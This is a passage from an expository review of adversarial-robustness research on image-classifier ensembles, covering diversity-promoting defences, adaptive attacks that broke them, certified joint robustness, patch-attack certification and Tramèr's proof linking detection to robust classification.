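By 2019 designers were training ensembles for diversity and testing them against at least some white-box attacks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) noticed that rewarding networks for making different mistakes, the obvious way to make them differ, also makes them less accurate. Their method, adaptive diversity promotion, leaves each network's top answer alone and makes the networks divide the remaining probability differently. Given a photograph of a dog, one of three networks might divide its remaining probability among "car", "frog" and "ship", while the other two each use a different set of three labels. An attack that pushes one network towards its second choice should then push the others towards different labels.

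To measure this, they take each member's probabilities for the nine wrong labels and scale them into a vector of length one. Three such vectors span a box with volume V, which is 1 when they are at right angles and close to 0 when they point the same way. Training minimises

Σₖ CEₖ − α · H − β · log V²,

where CEₖ is member k's ordinary classification loss and H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of how spread out it is. The entropy term is necessary. Pang and colleagues proved that without it the best solution is for every member to put all its probability on the right label, which leaves nothing to diversify.

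With three networks, the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images was 6.56%, slightly lower than the 6.78% of an ordinary ensemble. Under projected gradient descent with perturbations of up to 0.01 (about 2.5/255), accuracy was 48.4%, against 23.4% for the ordinary ensemble. Pang and colleagues also tried V² as an alarm score on 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered images. They plotted the share of attacks caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold and concluded from the curves that the score worked as a detector. The attacks in that test were strong enough to fool the ensemble nearly every time, but none tried to control the score.

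The weak point was the length of the attack. It took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value could travel a distance of ε at most. The attack began from a random change, and a value that began on the wrong side of the original could never reach the opposite limit. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took the published networks and strengthened the attack a little at a time, at the same budget:

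| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Steps three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| A second method on the surviving images | 5% |
| The second method repeated a few times | 0% |

The second method starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. The attacks did not exploit anything particular to diverse ensembles. The training had made effective perturbations harder to find, and ten short steps were too few to find them.

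Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the ensemble's answer, so they did not test the detection curves in the same way. V² is a smooth function of the members' outputs and could replace D in the joint objective, so it is doubtful that the curves would hold up under such an attack, though this is only a prediction.

Their study covered thirteen defences, and two more of them were ensembles. One gives each class a binary code and trains every network to predict a single bit, so no two networks learn quite the same task. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second result should have made them suspicious, since a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same grey square. The reported accuracies were too high because a chain of logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the logarithms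 brought accuracy below 20%, and targeting each of the nine wrong labels from five random starts brought it below 5%.

The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with the crude averaged objective. They knew this objective did not match the voting rule, but it still cut accuracy to 1.5% at the same budget.

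### Many weak defences

One possible reply is that these ensembles were too small and their members too similar. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argued in *ATHENA* that many diverse weak defences can make a strong one. Each weak defence is a classifier trained on images altered in a different way, such as rotation, compression or noise removal. ATHENA combines 22 of these classifiers for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 72 for handwritten digits, by averaging their outputs or taking a vote.

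The ensemble did well against attackers who knew only the original undefended network. On one CIFAR-100 attack, it made errors on 34.6% of the images, compared with 50.4% for an adversarially trained network. The benefit was smaller against attackers who trained a stand-in model on the ensemble's answers. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, 72% of these attacks transferred to the undefended network and 60% to a 12-member ensemble.

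Only the white-box test bears on the sceptics' argument, and it used a weak attack. The attack added a single-step perturbation against one member, crossed off every member that was now wrong, and moved on to another. It never checked whether later perturbations had undone earlier successes. Even so, with a generous limit on the total change, it fooled the majority vote on 71.8% of images, and about 18 of the 22 members were wrong on each of those. With a tight limit, it succeeded only 7.4% of the time.

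Meng and colleagues give two reasons to worry less about the high figure. The first is that the strongest images took 34 seconds each to make, 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended network, but that is not much of an obstacle to a motivated attacker. The second is that these images were so distorted that a person or a detector would probably notice. The detector they added caught 89.8% of the white-box images of digits, but they did not design their attack to evade it. They also adapted the detector from Feinman and colleagues' code, which implements methods that Carlini and Wagner had defeated three years earlier.

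They also ran a version of the joint attack that averaged the objective over all the members the attacker knew. As the known share rose from 20% to 100%, the attack succeeded more often without needing larger perturbations, though it took longer to compute. This is roughly what the sceptics would predict. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports separate adaptive attacks on ensembles of this type and concludes that the ensembles are less robust than their designers expected.

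### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In the most closely watched recent attempt, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) of Google DeepMind attached a small classifier to each of many layers of one network and treated the layers as an ensemble. They had observed that when an attack changes the final layer's classification from dog to car, the middle layers often still respond as they would to a dog. The network's input was a stack of copies of the image at four resolutions, each with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

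A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores and limits the influence of any single overconfident layer. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that class has in any layer. The final score for a class is its third-highest value across the layers (or the median, when the members are separate networks), so a class can win only if several layers support it.

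Without any adversarial training, the system reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, above the best published results of the time. Another encouraging sign was that perturbations made against the system often looked to people like the target class, as they do with networks known to be robust.

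In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the attack used in the original evaluation. They modified the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version nearby, and the attack found it only 60% of the time. The loss had sharp random spikes that would trap any gradient-based attack. They therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier system, and used the resulting images against the real one. They also averaged gradients over many random draws. The figures below are for networks trained with the released code, on 100 test images per dataset.

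| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made against the plain average, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attacks for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

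The network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained in 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same perturbation budget, though the attack was simpler.

These are corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that its code contained a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the perturbation limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The re-evaluation team acknowledged the mistake and now checks finished images with a separate program.

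Fort also disputes how much the corrected attack proves. He measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a larger version of the system that ensembles 54 layers. He also says that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two altered images with a short list of possible labels, and most of the audience chose the same wrong labels as the model. If this is common, the standard score counts some reasonable answers as failures. But two images and a short list of labels are weak evidence, and even 20% is less than half of what the original paper reported.

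Designers of newer systems are more open about this limit. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claims to attacks transferred from another model and calls attackers who know the defence an unsolved problem. *MAPE* (2026), on a method for removing perturbations, reports that every defence it compares is much weaker when the attacker has all the weights and knows the strategy.

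One apparent counterexample is *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), which reports high robust accuracy for a system that adds a second encoder to the one under attack, even when the attacker has access to both. However, the test used existing attacks, designed to work without knowledge of the final task. Given the record since 2017, it would be unwise to treat giving an attacker access to the encoders as equivalent to designing an attack around the system that combines them.

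### What the breaks leave open

Much of this evidence concerns the ensemble's combined answer, not whether it detects disagreement among its members. An attacker needs only a majority of members to defeat a majority vote, and the rest may still disagree enough to trigger a disagreement rule. Tramèr and colleagues leave as an exercise for the reader whether the binary-code ensemble would be more robust if it answered only when every bit matched. The tests of dropout, feature squeezing and the specialists did include a disagreement rule. The attacker won nearly every time, but had to make changes between 1.8 and about 5 times as large as before. Those attacks searched for the smallest change that worked, with no fixed limit on its size, so they do not measure what share of images would have withstood an attack under a given limit.

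Most of the attackers had every parameter of every module, which greatly affects the results. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, re-examined SHIELD, a vote among four networks trained on images with different levels of JPEG compression. An attacker with all four networks reduced its accuracy to 1.7%. In the original tests, the attacker knew only the networks' architecture and used older attacks, and accuracy fell by only 16.3%. *What's in the box?!* (2021) reports a similar pattern for models trained to be dissimilar. Attacks on all four models reduced accuracy to nearly zero, but larger sets were more robust when the attacker lacked some members.

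The small size of the images is less likely to explain why the defences failed. The SHIELD tests used ordinary ImageNet photographs, and with a budget of 16/255 the attacker could make the system output the label it had ranked least likely of 1,000 in 64.3% of cases. Larger images also give the attacker more pixels to change. *CARE* (2024), a study of machine learning for cybersecurity, finds that adaptive attacks easily defeat simple ensemble defences in that field too.

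The same SHIELD study contains a result that favours diversity. The original four networks all started from one pretrained network, and their weights were still similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64. When Cornelius and colleagues trained the four from scratch, the similarity fell to 0.42 and the success rate of the targeted attack fell from 64.3% to 48.9%, even though the attacker still had full knowledge of the ensemble. The ensemble remained far from secure, but making its members less alike did help. Tramèr and colleagues likewise say that some versions of the ideas behind the defences they broke may improve robustness, but that this needs to be shown against a strong adaptive attack.

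## The case that diversity helps under conditions that can be checked

Making the SHIELD networks less alike weakened the attack on them, but nobody could have predicted by how much. People who take the middle view want to know the size of this effect before they rely on an alarm. They care about an ensemble's joint vulnerability, but measures of how different its members look, such as Wei and Liu's kappa scores, predict it poorly. For a particular input, however, a proof can sometimes rule out joint vulnerability.

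### Three rules for combining answers

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, assume an attacker who has every model's parameters and knows how the system combines the answers. They define three rules and what it means for each to be robust on an image x with a given budget:

- **Unanimity.** The system answers only if all the models give the same label, and otherwise rejects the input. It is robust on x if no allowed change makes all the models agree on a wrong label.
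- **Majority.** The system answers only if more than half of the models give the same label. It is robust on x if no allowed change brings more than half of them to the same wrong label.
- **Averaging.** The system averages the models' scores for each class and picks the highest, so it never rejects. It is robust on x if no allowed change puts a wrong class on top.

Unanimity, the strictest disagreement rule, accepts an input only when all the models agree. If one model provably gives the true label for every altered version of x, the models can never all agree on a wrong one. Two models that each have weak spots near x can also be safe together, as long as no single change leads both to the same wrong label. Checking the models separately can therefore understate how robust the ensemble is.

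For a majority vote, the same kind of check requires more than half of the members to be robust and agree on the unaltered input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this condition for committees of language models.

### From a robust average to a robust alarm

Jonas and Evans prove that if the averaging rule is robust on an image, the unanimity rule is too. Write Zᵢ(x′)ₜ for the score that model i gives the true class t at an altered image x′. If averaging is robust, then for every allowed x′ and every wrong class u,

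Z₁(x′)ₜ + … + Zₙ(x′)ₜ > Z₁(x′)ᵤ + … + Zₙ(x′)ᵤ.

If every model scored u at least as high as t, the left side could not be larger. So at least one model must score t above u, and that model does not output u. The same is true for every wrong class, so the models cannot all output the same wrong class. Which model scores t higher can vary between altered images, so the proof also covers ensembles in which no model is robust on its own.

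This is useful because an averaged ensemble is one larger network, so tools for certifying single networks can handle it. Jonas and Evans mostly used a method that computes outer limits on the scores a network can produce within the budget. If the true class has the highest score everywhere inside those limits, the method certifies the image. Otherwise, the image may or may not be safe. An ensemble that fails under averaging can still have a reliable alarm, as in the stop-sign example with one overconfident model.

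The average also allows a more exact account of useful diversity. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, compute a guaranteed lower bound on each model's margin, the lead of the true class over a given wrong one. With weights αₖ, the bound for the ensemble is

Σₖ αₖcₖ − ε · ‖Σₖ αₖLₖ‖₁,

where cₖ is the constant part of model k's bound, Lₖ lists how steeply that bound changes with each pixel value, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. If the models are sensitive to the same pixels in the same directions, the ensemble's bound is only the weighted average of theirs. If their sensitivities partly cancel, it is better than the average. A designer can calculate this for any image, which is more than kappa offers. The measured gain was small, though. With 12 digit classifiers and a budget of 0.3, choosing the weights in this way reduced the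 share of images without a certificate from 36% under equal weights to 34%.

### One digit each

For their main experiment, Jonas and Evans trained networks on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They controlled the diversity with a ten-by-ten table with an entry for every pair of digits. An entry of 1 means the network is trained to resist attacks that turn the first digit into the second, and an entry of 0 means it is not. In the ten-model ensemble, each network protected images of one digit. In the two-model ensemble below, one network protected 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 and the other protected the rest, because attacks easily turn digits within these groups into one another.

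| Models | Rule | Images certified | Clean images rejected | Clean images misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, protecting all digits | – | 72.7% | – | 5.0% |
| Two | Unanimity | 77.3% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Two | Averaging | 78.1% | – | 3.0% |
| Five | Unanimity | 84.1% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Five | Averaging | 85.3% | – | 1.7% |
| Ten | Unanimity | 85.4% | 9.7% | 0.1% |
| Ten | Averaging | 85.6% | – | 1.5% |

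The gain comes from having each network protect a different digit. The network that protected the digit 3 had certificates for 84.2% of the 3s but only 8.5% of all images. Together, ten such networks cover about 85% of all images. All ten made the same mistake on only one of 1,000 clean images, a 6 that they classified as a 1.

This also explains why Jonas and Evans could certify almost nothing under the majority rule. With five specialists, usually only one is provably robust on a given image, and a majority needs three. The averaging proof does not help, since one very confident model can make the average correct while most of the others are wrong. The method therefore cannot rule out an attacker winning a majority, though this does not show that an attacker could.

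Specialists that resisted being pushed *towards* certain digits did much worse. A pair that split the odd and even target digits between them had certificates for only 35.6% of images. A better check might raise that figure. If one model never gives a wrong odd digit and the other never gives a wrong even one, they cannot agree on any wrong digit, even though neither is robust alone.

The ensemble's advantage over a single network depends on a weak baseline. Other researchers had already trained a single network to classify digits with certificates for 95.5% of images at the same budget, well above the ten-model ensemble's rate. The experiment shows that specialisation can increase the share of images one training method certifies, but the ensemble requires running ten networks and rejects almost a tenth of clean images. Jonas and Evans say that their methods could not yet scale beyond tiny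 models.

### How a combination can lose its guarantee

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade of certified models is not necessarily certified itself. A cascade runs its models in a fixed order and uses the first answer that comes with a certificate. If no model can certify its answer, the cascade uses the last model's answer.

Suppose that on a clean image model A answers "cat" without a certificate and model B answers "dog" with one. The cascade reports a certified "dog". A small change to the image then moves it further into A's "cat" region, where A can certify its answer, and the cascade switches to a certified "cat". Both models' certificates are valid, and B would still answer "dog". But B's guarantee does not cover the cascade, because the attacker can change which model gives the answer. A unanimity rule would have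 rejected both images, since the two models disagree on each.

The flaw matters in practice. On handwritten digits at a budget of 0.1, one cascade gave answers that were correct and reported as certified for 96.3% of images. An attack by Mangal and colleagues changed the answer on 88.7% of those images and reduced the cascade's accuracy to 11.2%. The best single model in that cascade had valid certificates for 95.5% of images. The damage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where a cascade with correct and reportedly certified answers for 64.9% of images at a budget of 2/255 kept 58.2% accuracy under attack.

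Mangal and colleagues also give a voting rule that does preserve the guarantee. It counts every member without a certificate on the current input as a vote against the winning label. The result is certified only if the certified votes for the winning label outnumber the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other label.

They illustrate it with three classifiers, each correct and robust on 50 of 100 images. If two of the three are robust on each of the first 75 images, the vote is certified on all 75. If instead at least one classifier is robust on every image, unanimity would never accept a wrong answer on any of the 100, but the vote could be certified on at most 50. The kind of diversity that helps therefore depends on the rule, since unanimity benefits when members are robust on different images and a vote needs their robustness to overlap. Mangal and colleagues found this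 balance difficult to strike on realistic datasets.

### Certificates for larger models

Much of the progress on scale has come from single networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on networks with a built-in limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how fast the output can change as the input changes. With this bound, a certificate takes only one run of the network. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to ImageNet networks with a billion parameters.

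One such network would be enough to give a unanimity alarm a guarantee at that scale. But if the other members have no certificates, checking each member separately certifies no more images than that network does alone, and every disagreement on a clean image adds a false alarm. The ensemble certifies more images only if other members are robust where that network isn't, or if someone can prove a guarantee for the members jointly.

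Certified detection is also possible with a single network. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a small change can move an image only slightly past the decision boundary, so the wrong class wins by a small margin. A detector that rejects every input with a small margin will catch every successful attack within the perturbation budget, provided the Lipschitz bound is valid.

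Ordinary networks have no useful bound of this kind, so the researchers estimate one near each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors flagged every successful attack they tried within the budget, and between 62% and 82% of those attacks also met the condition for a certificate. On an ImageNet vision transformer, a detector caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, but the budget was a Euclidean distance of only 0.1. Changing every value in a typical ImageNet input by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12. At a distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one detector flagged 93.6% of clean images, or 32.2% when the network had been adversarially trained.

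For ensembles, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, use randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the ensemble's most frequent answer. If that answer wins with probability at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires the answer to win on about 97.7% of noisy copies. Because the system estimates p by sampling, the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

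At that radius on CIFAR-10, a single network gave certified, correct answers for 37% of images, an earlier ensemble method for 46%, and the best version of CEAR for 51%. All five members of that version were trained with the same noise level. Giving each member a different level, which the researchers intended as a source of diversity, lowered the best figure to 49%, but at a radius of 0.75 it raised the figure from 31% to 36%. These certificates cover the ensemble's combined answer, and Sadig and colleagues do not test a disagreement alarm.

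### Proofs for patches

Disagreement alarms have their clearest guarantees against patch attacks, in which the attacker can change pixels arbitrarily but only inside one small square. The system makes many copies of the image, each with a different region masked, so that every possible patch falls entirely under at least one mask. Suppose the network labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly. After an attack, the copy whose mask covers the patch is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so it still gets the correct label. If the patch fools the network on the full image, the two labels disagree and the alarm goes off. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, because the patch can't affect the copy that hides it.

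Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, tested this rule on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image. The rule certified 69.3% of images and raised a false alarm on 16.0% of the clean images that the network had classified correctly. Their method, HiCert, also certifies images whose masked copies receive different labels, as long as the network has low confidence in the wrong labels. To make this safe, HiCert must raise an alarm whenever the network has low confidence in its label for any masked copy. At one setting, HiCert raised certified accuracy to 82.0% and the false alarm rate to 48.6%.

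Whether that is an improvement depends on how false alarms are counted. HiCert's 82.0% includes images that it flags even when nobody has altered them. Under Tramèr's score, these images are failures, and the certified share falls from 69.3% with the simpler rule to 42.4% with HiCert. HiCert suits a system where a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm and somebody can handle alarms on almost half of the correctly classified images.

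*CrossCert* (2024), by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, checks joint vulnerability almost exactly as the definition describes. It combines two different defences, one based on masks and one on votes among small pieces of the image. For each defence, it lists every pairing of a patch position and a wrong label that might get through without a warning. If the lists share no pairing, no patch can make both defences give the same wrong label unnoticed. With 1% patches on ImageNet, CrossCert certified detection on 67.8% of images. A single network with masked copies of the image reached 74.0% in the same tests, so using two different defences did not increase detection.

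### Forcing the alarm

CrossCert has the advantage of a second guarantee, against attackers who only want to disrupt the system. Under unanimity, such an attacker can force a rejection by fooling any one member, so each added member is another possible target. The ten digit specialists are an extreme case because nine of them were not trained to protect a given image. An attacker could probably have forced the ensemble to reject nearly any image, even though it was certified against wrong answers on 85% of them. Jonas and Evans did not test this.

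*ConfGuard* (2026) measures such an attack on a monitor for industrial maintenance software, which passes doubtful cases to human planners. By altering sensor readings, the attacker made the system abstain on 96.1% of queries. The operator can at least see the attack, but the planners still have to deal with the extra work.

One way to account for this is to penalize rejections. Chen and colleagues suggest a penalty of (1 − r/ε)ᵗ for rejecting an image that the attacker has changed by an amount r, where ε is the attacker's budget and t controls how quickly the penalty falls as r grows. The penalty is 1 for a clean image and 0 for one changed by the full budget.

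Preventing forced rejections altogether requires every member to keep giving the same correct answer under attack, which is a much stronger condition than having one robust member. CrossCert certifies an image in this stronger sense if both defences give it the same label and both can prove that no patch will change that label. This held for 44.7% of ImageNet images with 1% patches and 35.5% with 3% patches. For about another 23% of images with 1% patches, CrossCert could guarantee that any patch causing a wrong label would trigger the alarm, but it could not rule out that a patch would trigger the alarm.

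## Whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying correctly

CrossCert could rule out an unnoticed error for far more images than it could guarantee an unchanged answer for. This fits the intuition that noticing an attack should be easier than working out what the image originally showed, but Tramèr proved in 2022 that the intuition is mostly wrong for small pixel changes. A detector that works against changes up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that works against changes up to half that size, and a similar conversion works in the other direction.

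Tramèr illustrates the result with two invented claims about CIFAR-10 that are equivalent apart from computing time. One team reports a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and another reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. Readers in 2022 would have doubted the classifier, since the best result at 4/255 without extra training data was about 79%, but they would have had no obvious reason to doubt the detector.

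### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let f be a detector, meaning any function that takes an image and returns either a label or a rejection. Tramèr builds a classifier g from it. Given an image x̂ that an attacker may have altered, g does the following:

1. Run f on x̂. If f returns a label, return that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return the label f gives it.
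3. If there is no such image, guess.

By the theorem, g's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as f's robust accuracy with rejection at ε. On clean images, g is at least as accurate as f.

To see why, suppose f succeeds at budget ε on an image x with true label y. By the definition of that score, f labels x correctly, and for every altered version within ε it either returns y or rejects. Now let the attacker change x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If f accepts x̂, it must return y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search will always find an input that f accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x.

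The search may find a different image x′ first. But a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality), so

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

where d is the distance between two images. Since x′ is within ε of x and f accepts it, f must label it y. The classifier therefore returns the right answer in every case.

With a detector that works at 8/255, the attacker can move each pixel value by up to 4 steps and the search can move it by up to another 4. The resulting image is still within 8 steps of x, where f makes no undetected mistakes. If the attacker could use all 8 steps, the search would need another 8 to be sure of reaching x, and it might stop at an image 16 steps from x, where f could make undetected mistakes.

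The argument also implies that if no classifier can reach a certain robust accuracy at a given budget, no detector can reach it at twice that budget.

### The converse and error-correcting codes

Conversely, Tramèr builds a detector from a classifier. The detector classifies the input, searches for an image within ε/2 of it that gets a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one.

Suppose the classifier is robust on x at ε/2, so it gives every image within ε/2 of x the correct label y. The detector therefore accepts the unaltered x. Now suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε, and the detector accepts the result x̂ with some label u. Then the classifier gives every image within ε/2 of x̂ the label u. The image halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so its label is both y and u, which means u is correct.

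This detector handles a larger perturbation budget than the classifier, but it raises false alarms because it answers a clean image correctly only if the classifier is robust on that image. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's catalogue is listed at 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. If these figures are exact, the converse turns the model into a detector with at least 75.28% robust accuracy with rejection at 16/255. But the detector would answer only 75.28% of clean images correctly. It would reject about 18% of all clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

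The factor of two also appears in coding theory. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Flipping one or two bits produces an invalid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. This works for one flipped bit but fails for two, because if 000 becomes 110, the nearest valid message is 111. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct about half as many. In Tramèr's analogy, clean images are the valid messages, the attack is the noise, and the search in g finds a nearby valid message.

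### Why the theorem covers ensembles

The proof does not depend on how f works internally. A disagreement alarm may combine any number of encoders with a measure of difference and a threshold, but it still takes an image and returns a label or a rejection, so it is a detector in Tramèr's sense.

If five encoders under a unanimity rule have 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255, then anyone with enough computing time could use them to build a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Whenever the encoders disagreed about an image, the classifier would search within 4/255 of it for a version on which all five agree, and use that label. Diversity might make such a detector work, but a designer who claims that it does is also claiming that diversity largely solves robust classification.

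### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. Most of the papers did not report robust accuracy with rejection, so he estimated a lower limit for it. The system fails on an image if it misclassifies the clean version, raises a false alarm on it, or misses an attack on it. The share of failures therefore cannot exceed the sum of the rates of these three errors.

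A CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had a clean error of 5%, missed up to 19% of attacks and raised false alarms on up to 20% of clean images. The attacks took the detector into account and could move an image by a Euclidean distance of 4, which is like changing every pixel value by about 18/255. The implied robust accuracy with rejection is at least

1 − (0.05 + 0.19 + 0.20) = 0.56.

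By the theorem, that implies that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at that distance, so the tested attacks were probably far from the strongest possible.

The same detector's results on handwritten digits are even harder to believe. The reported rates implied 74% robust accuracy with rejection at a budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3 with a real 8.

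The table shows eight of Tramèr's comparisons. The detectors include those by Lee, Li, Roth and Jha (each with colleagues) and by Hendrycks and Gimpel, all published between 2017 and 2019. Budgets not written as fractions are Euclidean distances.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier there, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
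| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of them, but one detector implied a robust accuracy of only 7%, when the record was 5%. The detectors by Roth and Jha implied classifiers below the record, but this doesn't show that their results were right.

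Feature squeezing and the dropout detector from Feinman and colleagues, both among the twelve, are the closest to disagreement alarms. Adaptive attacks had already defeated both, but the theorem would have given reason to doubt them even if no one had designed an attack.

Tramèr treats the detection rates in these papers as estimates of the worst case. One could object that many of the papers tested only a fixed set of attacks and may never have meant to make a claim about the worst case. Their rates may be accurate for the attacks tested but provide little evidence about adaptive attackers.

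### Certified detectors and classifiers

Certified accuracy allows a cleaner comparison because a weak attack cannot inflate it. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier Tramèr found had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% at 8/255. With both perturbation sizes doubled, to 8/255 and 16/255, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. Although the two methods were developed separately, the detector tolerates perturbations about twice as large as the classifier does at similar accuracy, which matches the factor of two in the theorem.

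The close match is better read as evidence about what current methods can do than as a consequence of the theorem. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget, so a slow classifier with much better certificates would not be surprising.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) presents a later certified detector with several rejection classes. It reports a verified error of 57.55% at 8/255 and 62.81% at 16/255, which would mean about 42% and 37% robust accuracy. The 37% is too high under Tramèr's score, which counts a rejected clean image as a failure. Under that score, error under attack can't be lower than error on clean images, which is 66.25% for the detector at 16/255. The detector can therefore score at most 33.75% at 16/255, which again is very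 close to the classifier's 33% at half the budget. At 8/255 it can score at most 42%, three points above the older classifier.

Rejection also raises the certified share when the budget stays the same. At 8/255, the share rises from 33% for the classifier to 37% for Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector. At 16/255, the best classifier without rejection in the 2022 comparison certifies 23% and the same detector certifies 32%. Doubling the tolerated distance is a real gain, especially at large budgets, where classifiers do badly.

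### The comparison with current classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's audit, so a detector's claimed robustness now has to be higher before it looks implausible. Bunzel takes his figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The table lists the most robust model in each category and the perturbation budget at which a detector with a higher score would imply a new record for robust classification.

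| Images | Classifier's budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Corresponding detector budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (Euclidean) | 95.51% | 87.28% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8/255 |

Several claims in the audit still look too good, although the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024 and better ones may exist. Lee and colleagues' detector implies 81% at 10/255 and Li and colleagues' implies 80% at 13/255, but no listed CIFAR-10 model exceeds 75.28% even at the smaller budget of 8/255. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, where the record is 62.12% even at 4/255. The leaderboard has no category for a Euclidean distance of 2, so it has no newer figure to compare with the 56% that Raghuram and colleagues' detector implies.

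The best listed classifier now does almost as well at 8/255 as Tramèr's did at 4/255, although his was trained without extra data. Progress on ordinary classification has therefore increased the perturbation distance that classifiers can withstand by nearly as much as rejection could under the theorem.

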